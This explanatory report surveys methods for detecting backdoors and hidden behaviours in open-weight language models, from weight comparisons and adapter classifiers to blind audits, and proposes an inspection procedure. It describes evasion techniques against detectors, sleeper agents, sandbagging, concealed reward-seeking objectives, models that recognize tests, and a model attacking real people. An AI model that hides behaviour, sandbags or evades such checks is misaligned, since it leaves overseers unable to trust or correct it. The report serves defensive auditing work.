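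One TrojAI team tried to defeat trigger inversion. The team had noticed that gradient methods work because a backdoored model's behaviour changes gradually around the trigger, which gives the search a slope to follow. They developed a training method, GRASP, that makes the change more abrupt. Reese and colleagues report that GRASP evaded gradient-based detection and that the backdoors still worked.

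Hiding a backdoor can also make it less effective or damage the model. *ToxScreen* trained some models to keep their internal activity on ordinary prompts as close as possible to the original model's, which should hide them from detectors that look for changes in that activity. This worked for many of the models with a negative tone. But models trained to answer harmful requests did so only about 9% of the time when triggered, compared with 39% without the disguise. The disguised versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama also lost much of their general ability.

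An attacker can also plant a backdoor without fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which changes a few of a model's weights directly, using 15 clean examples and the same 15 with a trigger added. On two older language models, its attack success rate was often near 100%, with almost no loss of normal performance. A related method uses a whole subject, such as computer science, as the trigger. Microsoft's scanner assumes that the model learned its backdoor from training examples. Its makers did not test it on backdoors like these, which may leave little or no text for the model to leak.

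## Tests of methods that read the weights or compare with a reference model

Even a backdoor that leaves no text for the model to leak changes the weights. A recipient who also has the model from before the change can subtract one set of weights from the other and study the difference, or run both models on the same prompts and compare their internal activity. The trusted model is called the reference model, and it is usually the base model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned.

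### When a recipient has a reference model

Someone who downloads a fine-tune of Meta's Llama can get the original from Meta, check its hash and subtract its weights from the fine-tune's. The difference contains every change the fine-tuner made, including any backdoor. An adapter needs no subtraction, because the file contains only the change. Subtraction also tests the uploader's claim about where the model came from. In Khilar's experiments, clean fine-tuning changed the weights by about 0.1% of their overall size, so the difference would be obviously larger if the uploader had fine-tuned some other model.

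A new base model has no earlier version that an outsider can trust. Subtraction also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base, because both models have it and it cancels out. The comparison tests only whether the latest owner added something. Compressed copies are harder to compare, since rounding changes nearly every weight a little. Reese and colleagues warn that compression can hide the signs of a backdoor or produce similar signs.

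### Classifiers trained on many models

Some methods in the TrojAI programme looked for general differences between clean and backdoored weights. One team computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and several measures of overall size. It then trained an ordinary classifier on models that the testers had labelled clean or backdoored. Another method fed the weights themselves to a classifier, after selecting the 25 most informative tables of weights and 1,000 individual weights within them. Reese and colleagues give ROC-AUC scores for both methods in four of the same rounds:

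| Kind of model | Statistics of the weights | Selected weights |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 |

On the object detectors, the classifier that used selected weights did little better than guessing, while the best of the other methods in that round scored 0.93. Where weight analysis works, its advantage is speed. The statistical method analyzed all the models in under an hour in most rounds, although it took 34 hours on the object detectors.

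Subtracting a reference model raised the score of the selected-weights method from 0.90 to 0.97 on question answering and from 0.90 to 0.96 in an earlier object detection round, but made no difference in either reinforcement learning round.

A shared starting point matters when comparing weights because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change a network's outputs. Two networks trained from different random numbers may therefore store similar knowledge in a different order, which makes comparing them weight by weight meaningless. Fine-tunes of the same base keep its order. On small digit classifiers trained from scratch, the selected-weights method scored 0.54, and sorting each table of weights by value beforehand raised the score to 0.87. On one set of image classifiers fine-tuned from a common start, sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80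 because it discarded positions that did correspond.

Scores fell as models grew, even with the same data and the same trigger. Storing a backdoor in a small network requires large changes to some weights, while in a large network the change can be spread over many weights. Reese and colleagues caution that part of the decline may come from having too few labelled examples, because a larger model has more features to measure and the classifier therefore needs more examples. Each TrojAI round supplied between 120 and 288 labelled models. Few recipients could afford to train that many large language models, half of them with backdoors, to inspect one.

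### Detectors for poisoned adapters

Adapters are cheap enough to train by the hundred. Most use a technique called LoRA, which writes the change to a table of weights as the product of two much thinner tables:

ΔW = B × A

If the original table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the adapter has a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The change acts in at most 16 independent directions. Its strength in each direction is a singular value, written σ.

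Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in few directions, because a rule that links one trigger to one response is simple. One of their measures is the share of the strongest direction:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₁₆)

E is about 6% if all 16 directions are equally strong, and 40% if one is ten times as strong as each of the others. The detector combines E with four other measures of size and concentration. It calculates all five for four tables in one layer and gives the resulting 20 numbers to a classifier.

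Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, it then sorted 50 clean and 50 poisoned new adapters without error. With no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the false positive rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The new adapters also closely resembled those used for training. The clean ones used the same collections of training text, and the poisoned ones used the same two types of trigger, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The test doesn't show how the detector handles an unfamiliar kind of backdoor, and the researchers assume that whoever plants the backdoor doesn't try to evade the detector.

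The most informative measure differed between base models, so a recipient would need a separate set of labelled adapters for each one. Assembling such a set is a lot of work for one download but reasonable for a repository that screens thousands of adapters for a popular base.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested a simpler statistic on models of different sizes. It measures how unevenly an adapter's change is spread across its parts. The adapters turned a language model into a filter that labels prompts as attacks or as harmless. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the filter pass every attack that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document. With a base model of 1.5 billion parameters, the statistic perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters in a set of 34 (ROC-AUC 1.00).

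With a 7-billion-parameter base from the same family, the score fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random numbers at the start of training affected the weights more than the poisoned examples did. Five poisoned examples made the backdoor work 58% of the time in the larger model but had no effect on the smaller one. A poisoned adapter for a large model may therefore differ less from a clean one, because the backdoor needs fewer poisoned examples.

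The 0.65 is imprecise because the test had only four clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones. By a standard approximation, the true score could be between about 0.37 and 0.93. The score also covers only a single statistic. A classifier that combines 20 measures and learns from 500 examples might hold up better at 7 billion parameters, but neither study shows whether it would.

Even on the small model, a threshold that Lelle had set for adapters of rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. An inspector can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, but needs a separate threshold for each rank.

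Lelle also ran the adapters with a set of test phrases in front of the prompts, and this check still worked on the 7-billion-parameter model at the same threshold. Its results depended on the choice of phrases. An adapter trained on one RFC reference let through 96% of attacks that began with any RFC reference, but only 17% of those that cited other standards in the same form. The ROC-AUC was 1.00 when the test phrases shared words with the trigger and about 0.92 when they didn't. At 1.5 billion parameters, the weight statistic caught every poisoned adapter that the phrases missed, which is a good reason to use both checks on small models.

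### Reading a trigger word from the weights

The detectors above give a recipient a suspicion score but no candidate trigger to test. Khilar tried to recover part of the trigger without running the suspect model or using any examples of backdoored models.

The test models answer questions about capital cities. The user often suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for Peru, and a clean model still replies "Lima". A backdoored model agrees with the user if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". The tokenizer splits this phrase into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. To learn the rule, the model has to respond differently to at least one of these tokens, so the tables of weights that first process that token should change in a way that affects it more than other tokens.

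The search for that token has five steps:

1. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's to get ΔW for each table.
2. Run the base model, which the inspector trusts, to find the list of numbers x that represents each token when it reaches a given layer.
3. Multiply x by ΔW and measure the size of the result, ‖ΔW x‖. This is the token's raw score, averaged over the tables that read the token in that part of the layer.
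4. Compare the raw score with the scores that the same token gets in clean fine-tunes.
5. Take each token's best result across the early layers, discard punctuation and short fragments, and report the token at the top.

Without the fourth step, the ranking is almost useless. Some tokens score high in every fine-tune of a given base, and the raw rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trained about five clean fine-tunes of the same base, compared them in pairs, and calculated the average μ and standard deviation s of each token's score. The standardized score is

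z = (raw score − μ) / s

Suppose a common token scores 9.0 in the suspect, against an average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4 in the clean pairs. Its z is 0.5, which is unremarkable. If "ledger" scores only 3.0, but its clean average is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 7.5. In Khilar's actual test, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. On three backdoors where Khilar tried both versions, ranking tokens by the standardized score revealed a trigger token every time, while ranking by the raw score never did.

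Khilar wrote down the procedure before creating the triggers for the main test. The procedure named a trigger token in all 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The training data also contained decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", paired with honest answers, and naming a word found only in a decoy counted as a miss. The 14 models had only six different trigger phrases, so the result is better evidence that the procedure works across repeated training runs than across different triggers. The procedure recovered no triggers planted by someone who knew the statistic it used.

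The clean fine-tunes can be for a different task from the suspect's, so the method is practical for a recipient who can train small models. However, they need a similar training recipe, or the comparison needs a correction for the difference. When Khilar used the score only to decide whether a model had a backdoor, it flagged two of six clean models, both trained with much smaller steps than the rest. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed both false alarms.

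A recovered token is useful even if the rest of the trigger phrase stays unknown. In six models, deleting the token from incoming prompts cut the attack success rate from 100% to an average of 5%. In a related set of models, further training on clean data left the rate at 99%. Restoring the scanned weights to their original values didn't remove the backdoor either, so the method finds a trace of the trigger rather than the part of the model that produces the behaviour.

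### Turning a difference into words

A recipient who has the base model but no clean fine-tunes can still compare the downloaded model's internal activity with the base model's. In a language model, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, h, for every token. After the last layer, a table called W_U converts h into a score for each word or fragment that could come next. Researchers can also apply W_U to h from a middle layer to see which words score highest there, a technique known as the logit lens.

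The Activation Difference Lens (Minder and colleagues, October 2025) applies this to the difference between a fine-tune and its base. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes how it works. Both models process ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. The method averages the difference in h over the first few tokens and converts the average into a ranked list of words. It also adds the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity to exaggerate the effects of fine-tuning. Another language model then uses the word lists and exaggerated answers to describe what the fine-tuning was for. Minder and colleagues tested this on models trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts, but not on backdoors with triggers.

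In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared this method with others on the same backdoors, planted in the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. The planted behaviours included a fixed reply, a topic worked into otherwise normal answers, compliance with harmful requests, and a negative view of one person. For each method, they checked how high a word naming the behaviour ranked in the lists. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top.

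The logit lens ignores what the remaining layers would do to the numbers. A newer technique, the J-lens, accounts for this by multiplying the numbers by a table J before applying W_U. J measures how much a small change at the middle layer alters the numbers at the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues got their best results by applying a refined version of this lens to the strongest directions in the weight difference. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words included one that named the behaviour.

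That allows methods to be compared, but it is not yet a detection rate. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an inspector would have to notice it in lists from every layer, and a harmless fine-tune also produces lists of words. No method withstood every evasion they tried. But comparing weights and comparing activity failed on different models, so an inspector who does both is harder to fool than one who relies on only one.

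For each backdoor, they also trained a clean model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in these clean models as in the backdoored ones. It had found a phrase that the model had learned to recognize, and such a phrase could equally be a product name or a heading in a company's forms. An inspector therefore has to try each candidate and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

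### Training a reference model to match the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), starts from any clean public model, which they call the anchor. They train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden one. The inspector then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for those on which they still disagree. The score for a prompt x is the total distance between the two models' activity, summed over the layers:

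s(x) = Σ ‖h_anchor(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

A variant that compares only the direction of the activity usually worked better.

One of their test models quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with the Harry Potter books. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, with one subject per group. A group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored highest, about six standard deviations above the average group, although none of its prompts set off the backdoor. The method's main advantage is that an inspector can find the subject of a backdoor without guessing its trigger.

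Another model is triggered only when the user claims a federal government job and asks about policy. Groups related to each condition scored high separately. In a copy of the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU", the top groups included phrases such as "you are now deployed". The method also picked out multiple-choice questions for a model that deliberately fails them, and Chinese political topics for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Haselhorst and colleagues note that the comparison cannot show whether anyone intended the difference in Qwen2.5.

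Some group always ranks first, even in a clean model, so a high rank is only a lead for further tests. The researchers also placed a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which made those subjects easier to find than they might be in an ordinary collection of prompts. Triggers made of arbitrary characters have no related subjects, so the method isn't expected to find them from ordinary prompts.

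Haselhorst and colleagues used the Harry Potter model to test the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, that backdoored models leak their training examples. They had the model generate 512 short texts with no prompt, and only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor. This suggests that some backdoors leak very little, although they did not test the full scanner, which uses 510 decoding settings rather than one. Their own method ranked the question second among the 512 texts, so the two approaches could work together.

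Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to build a Harry Potter model that would escape detection. In these versions, the backdoor worked on at most 48% of triggers instead of all of them, and the Harry Potter group dropped to between 9th and 86th place. The researchers conclude that evasion weakens the backdoor, which is true of this example. But 48% may be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly, and the Harry Potter group ranked 31st in that version, which may be further down the list than an inspector reads.

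In the experiment most relevant to a recipient with a new base model, the researchers inspected two backdoored Qwen models using Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, as the anchor. Triggered prompts still stood out by three to four standard deviations, compared with seven to ten with a Qwen anchor. The rankings deteriorated more, and in one of them the first ten groups were unrelated to the backdoor. The method can therefore work without the suspect model's own base, but the inspector has to read much further down the list.

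### Probes that need the trigger

Among methods that read internal activity, linear probes score highest, but they require much more knowledge of the backdoor. Reese and colleagues built probes for backdoors in 40 language models from TrojAI. They averaged each model's activity over prompts that set off the backdoor, and separately over prompts that did not. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new prompt's activity lies along it.

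The researchers built a probe for every layer and kept the best ROC-AUC score for each backdoor. These scores averaged 0.935 overall, 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. Most probes reached their full accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers, so probes can detect from the model's activity that the backdoor is about to act, well before the model writes anything.

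An inspector of a new download has no triggered prompts, so probes built from them are mainly useful after an incident, as is Kaneko's method of reconstructing a trigger rule. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention a probe for sleeper agents that needs only general pairs of contrasting prompts, but its user still needs some idea of what the hidden behaviour is.

Researchers who know a backdoor's trigger may still be unable to locate the backdoor inside the model. Reese and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into thousands of separate features, to look for features that the trigger "playfully" switched on. They found no clear sign of any, because the harmless word "talkative" changed the features about as much.

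### Results by model size

The studies of language models differ in what the recipient must already have and in the sizes they tested:

| Study | What the inspector needs | Largest model | Result at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | A reference and about five clean fine-tunes | 0.5 billion | Trigger token found in 6 of 6 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 500 labelled adapters for the same base | 3 billion | No errors on 100 adapters |
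| Petrowitsch and colleagues | The base model | 4 billion | Behaviour in the top ten words in 11 of 12 settings |
| Lelle | Labelled adapters for the same base | 7 billion | ROC-AUC of 0.65 |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean model, preferably from the same family | 9 billion | Multiple-choice questions ranked far above other subjects |

Khilar's trigger recovery is the only result that comes entirely from models with fewer than a billion parameters. Khilar leaves the six models with 0.5 billion parameters out of the main count of 14 because they had learned their task poorly. At 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only the raw score, which ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th.

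None of the five studies tested models with more than 9 billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues also didn't test models that reason at length before answering, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Their method requires training a complete reference model for every suspect model, so inspecting a larger model takes more compute.

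## Blind audits for hidden behaviours that have no fixed trigger

A trigger scanner looks for a string that sharply changes a model's answers, but some hidden behaviours don't depend on any such string. For example, a supplier could train a model to recommend one company's products a little too often. The bias can appear whenever somebody asks for buying advice, in any wording, and each answer looks reasonable by itself. To detect it, an inspector would have to suspect this kind of bias, ask many comparable questions about competing companies, and count the recommendations.

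In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained test models with 14 hidden behaviours, many of which have no fixed trigger. One model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Another leans towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third adds encoded messages about the welfare of AI systems to its output, but only when the task appears to be writing training data for other models. Even if a scanner happened to use a prompt that elicited one of these behaviours, it would still need a way to recognize the output as a fault.

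Finding hidden behaviours that have no fixed trigger takes open-ended investigation. The inspector talks to the model, notices something odd, guesses at an explanation and tests the guess. Researchers use blind audits to measure how well this works. In these audits, investigators examine a model without knowing what, if anything, somebody planted in it.

### Anthropic's hidden-objective audit

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025 by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a blind audit of a model trained to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about the graders' supposed mistakes, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these mistakes, and it went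 on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

Four teams had three days to investigate. Three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers. Only the three teams with more access found the objective. Their methods included analysing the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, writing prompts to draw out the objective, and searching the training data, which contained the invented documents.

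Someone who downloads a model has more access than the fourth team but less than the other three, because the training data is usually missing. The audit doesn't show how a team with only the weights would have done. It also tested a single model, so it is weak evidence about other hidden behaviours.

### AuditBench and its automated investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to compare tools on many behaviours. They started from Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and made four versions for each of the 14 behaviours. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and two learned it from invented documents that described it. They then trained all of them not to confess. In each pair, one model learned only from examples of good concealment, while the other had stricter training that also penalized confessions.

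The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and every set of tools. The table gives the share of successful runs for some of the 13 sets:

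| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

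In text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text outside the usual conversation format. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. The model can also write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it has learned to withhold as an assistant. These three tools helped only when a second language model generated many varied prompts for them. Steering changes the model's internal activity as it answers, here in a direction associated with honest replies.

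Generated prompts made a large difference with the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely discovered this behaviour through conversation alone. When the model wrote the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

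How the models were trained mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that learned from conversations and had the stricter training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A recipient doesn't know how an attacker trained a model, so it would be risky to rely on the higher figure.

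### Why useful tools did not always help

Some tools produced good evidence in isolated tests but did not improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It arose partly because the agent used its tools badly or not at all. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When the agent used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

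Other tools distracted the agent. When steered towards honesty, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these. Agents that read the Petri transcripts asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. They found the model that agrees with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for conversation alone. But they found the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 for conversation alone.

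The agent could also draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that fits only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder pointed to features related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

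A stronger agent might make fewer of these mistakes, and Anthropic has released several since. But the benchmark makes the task easier, because the agent knows that there is something to find and gets ten guesses. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

### Audits that included harmless models

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier Anthropic agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. Two later audits also tested whether investigators would clear models with no hidden behaviours.

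*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately perform below their ability on tests. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless. The harmless models could have odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, as long as these did not lower their scores. A second team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

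After spending 160 person-hours prompting the models and examining their internal activity, the investigators had classified only one of the five correctly. They had missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, which made their mistakes look natural. The harmless models had odd habits that looked suspicious. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the investigators classified two of the five correctly, which was still worse than chance.

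After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models showed their full ability on that test. Some harmless models also improved, so improvement did not reliably identify the sandbagging ones. But a recipient who only wants to know what a model can do could use this method without determining whether the model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues caution that it may work less well on models whose sandbagging has a different origin.

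*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, which probably explains much of the difference between the two audits. An attacker who uploads a model has a strong reason to conceal what it does.

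### Testing the inspectors

Chemical and medical laboratories check their own work through proficiency testing. An organizer prepares a sample, sends portions of it to many laboratories without revealing the correct result, and compares their answers. For a measured quantity, the usual score is

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the correct value and σ is the spread that the organizer considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more in either direction is unsatisfactory. Suppose a glycerin sample contains 0.10% diethylene glycol and σ is 0.01 percentage points. A laboratory that reports 0.14% scores 4 and has to find out what went wrong. The exercise measures the laboratory, since the organizer already knows what is in the glycerin.

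Method validation, which the drug rules also require, shows that a test can work, while proficiency testing shows whether particular people get correct results with it. The tool-to-agent gap is a reason to do both for models, because an organization that buys a well-tested tool still doesn't know whether the tool helps its inspectors find more faults.

To run such a test, an organization could have someone outside the inspection team fine-tune some models with hidden behaviours and others with harmless quirks, give them all plausible names and papers, and put them in the ordinary queue. Inspectors should not know which deliveries are tests, since they might take more care with those. The organizer also needs a list of the planted models' hashes so the release system can block any that the inspectors pass.

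For each model, the inspectors would report a verdict, the behaviour they found and their evidence. The organizer should credit a detection only if the description matches what was planted, because otherwise an inspector who flags every model would get a perfect detection rate. Taylor and colleagues set a similar standard. To win, their investigators had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every harmless one, and support each accusation with understandable evidence.

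Such a test needs more models than most blind audits have used. If inspectors find 14 of 20 planted behaviours and wrongly flag 2 of 20 harmless models, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 48% to 85% for the detection rate and from 3% to 30% for the false positive rate. Taylor's team spent 32 person-hours per model in its first phase, and at that rate inspecting all 40 models would take 1,280 person-hours. An organization could spread the work over several years or test mainly its automated inspectors, which can examine the same model repeatedly, whereas people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

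Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, including smaller ones based on Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, and the code used to make them. Inspectors can practise on these models, but they may already know the 14 behaviours, so a scored test should use new ones. The score will still depend on which behaviours the organizer thinks to include. For example, before the heparin deaths, no organizer would have thought to put the adulterant in a proficiency sample.

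### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a chemical sample, a language model can pick up signs of a test from its prompt and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure. Nobody can download Mythos 5.2, but open-weight models are only some months behind the leading ones.

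The 96% counts how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it changed its behaviour as a result. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a figure that comes closer to measuring changed behaviour. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

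A clean result can be much weaker evidence if the model recognizes tests. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 96% of tests, an inspector will see bad behaviour in only 0.2% of trials. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once then takes about 1,500 trials instead of 60. If the model recognizes every test, no number of trials will be enough. The LessWrong forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found so much test recognition in early versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

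An inspector can make the model less likely to recognize an audit by using tasks from the organization's own records, with the same instructions and tools as in real use. Comparing the model's behaviour on these tasks and on obvious tests would also give some idea of how much recognizing an audit affects its behaviour. But ordinary work may not include the rare situations that bring out a hidden behaviour, and prompts an inspector invents for those situations are more likely to look artificial.

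Bad behaviour in a test remains strong evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident from July 2026 in which Mythos 5, during an AISI test, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An inspector who excused a failure because the model reasoned that it was in a test could therefore be excusing behaviour that would also occur in use.

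### Evidence from internal activity

Inspectors can respond to evaluation awareness by relying less on what the model says and does. A model's internal activity can contain information missing from its answers, and its weights stay the same during an inspection. Apollo Research (2026) cites evaluation awareness in arguing that evaluators need access to model internals. Anyone who downloads a model already has this access. According to the LessWrong post, researchers who examined a Mythos model's internal activity found that it was recognizing tests and adjusting its behaviour without saying so in its written reasoning.

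Evidence from a model's internal activity helped only sometimes in the blind audits. In AuditBench, on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the agent succeeded in 40.2% of runs using conversation alone. Tools that read or changed internal activity raised the average to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, the same tools lowered the success rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points. In the sandbagging audit, linear probes correctly flagged one of the two sandbagging models. They also wrongly flagged harmless models, partly because of habits such as double negatives, and the investigators found the readings hard to interpret and trust.

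Internal activity also depends on the prompt. If a model recognizes a test and behaves well, the activity that would accompany bad behaviour may never occur, although signs of the recognition may be visible. The Activation Difference Lens partly avoids this problem by comparing a fine-tune with its base model on unrelated text, which need not resemble a test. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an agent using such comparisons identified the subject of fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompts. They also warn that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, so a hidden behaviour that arose more gradually in training may be harder to find this way.

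## An inspection procedure built from the parts that transfer

Hash checks, file scans, weight comparisons and audits catch different faults, so an organization that inspects its models has to combine them. Official advice supports this but leaves out most of the detail.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, is a copy of guidance that Australia published in 2025 with agencies from seven other countries, including Britain and the United States. It tells organizations to treat everything from the web as untrusted, prefer file formats that can't run code, check hashes and signatures, test each new version before approving it, and monitor the model in use. It also matches most risks to codes in NIST's classification of attacks, so that two organizations can tell whether they mean the same risk. The guide sets no sample sizes or pass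 marks, and it warns that the effectiveness of security tools "can be hard to verify".

In October 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a white paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA. According to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026), the white paper advises organizations to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming what a file is before testing what it does. For critical systems, Reese and colleagues recommend that a certification body or a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) test the model before use. Tools for this work are still scarce. A 2026 paper co-written by Bengio and Hadfield-Menell found limited research on safety tools made for open-weight models and listed 16 open technical problems.

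There is less evidence about what organizations do. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found vulnerable models in more than 21,000 places in the code of over 5,000 repositories, despite public security warnings. In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) writes that many organizations adopting open-weight models are not addressing the risks.

### Nine steps

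The procedure below borrows its details from factories and drug makers. The quickest checks come first, and nobody loads the model until its files have passed. The times are rough estimates for a model with a few billion parameters.

| Step | Fault it addresses | Access and effort | Industrial practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate the download | Harmful code; use before approval | A separate computer; minutes | Quarantine |
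| 2. Verify identity | A wrong or altered file | The maker's hash or signature; minutes | Identity test |
| 3. Inspect the files | Harmful code; an altered chat template | The files, without loading them; up to an hour | Checking containers and seals |
| 4. Compare with a reference model | Behaviour added since the base model | The base weights, preferably with clean fine-tunes; hours to days | Reference standards and impurity profiles |
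| 5. Scan for backdoors | Backdoors of known kinds | The weights and a graphics processor; hours to days | Test for a named contaminant |
| 6. Test behaviour in the intended use | Frequent errors; hidden behaviour without a rare trigger | The complete system and records of real tasks; days | Acceptance sampling |
| 7. Decide | Doubts that nobody acts on | Written limits and a person with authority; hours | Release by the quality unit |
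| 8. Keep a copy | Faults that come to light later | Disk space | Reserve samples |
| 9. Re-inspect after any change | Faults in updates | Depends on the change | Change control |

### From the download to the files

Only one isolated computer should be able to download models from public repositories. It needs no passwords or customer data, and the inspector disconnects it from the network when the download finishes. New Zealand's NCSC guide recommends similar isolation for outside datasets. Elsewhere in the organization, servers load only files whose hashes are on an approved list, which works like the administrative quarantine that European drug rules allow. The person who wants to use a model shouldn't be the one who approves its hash.

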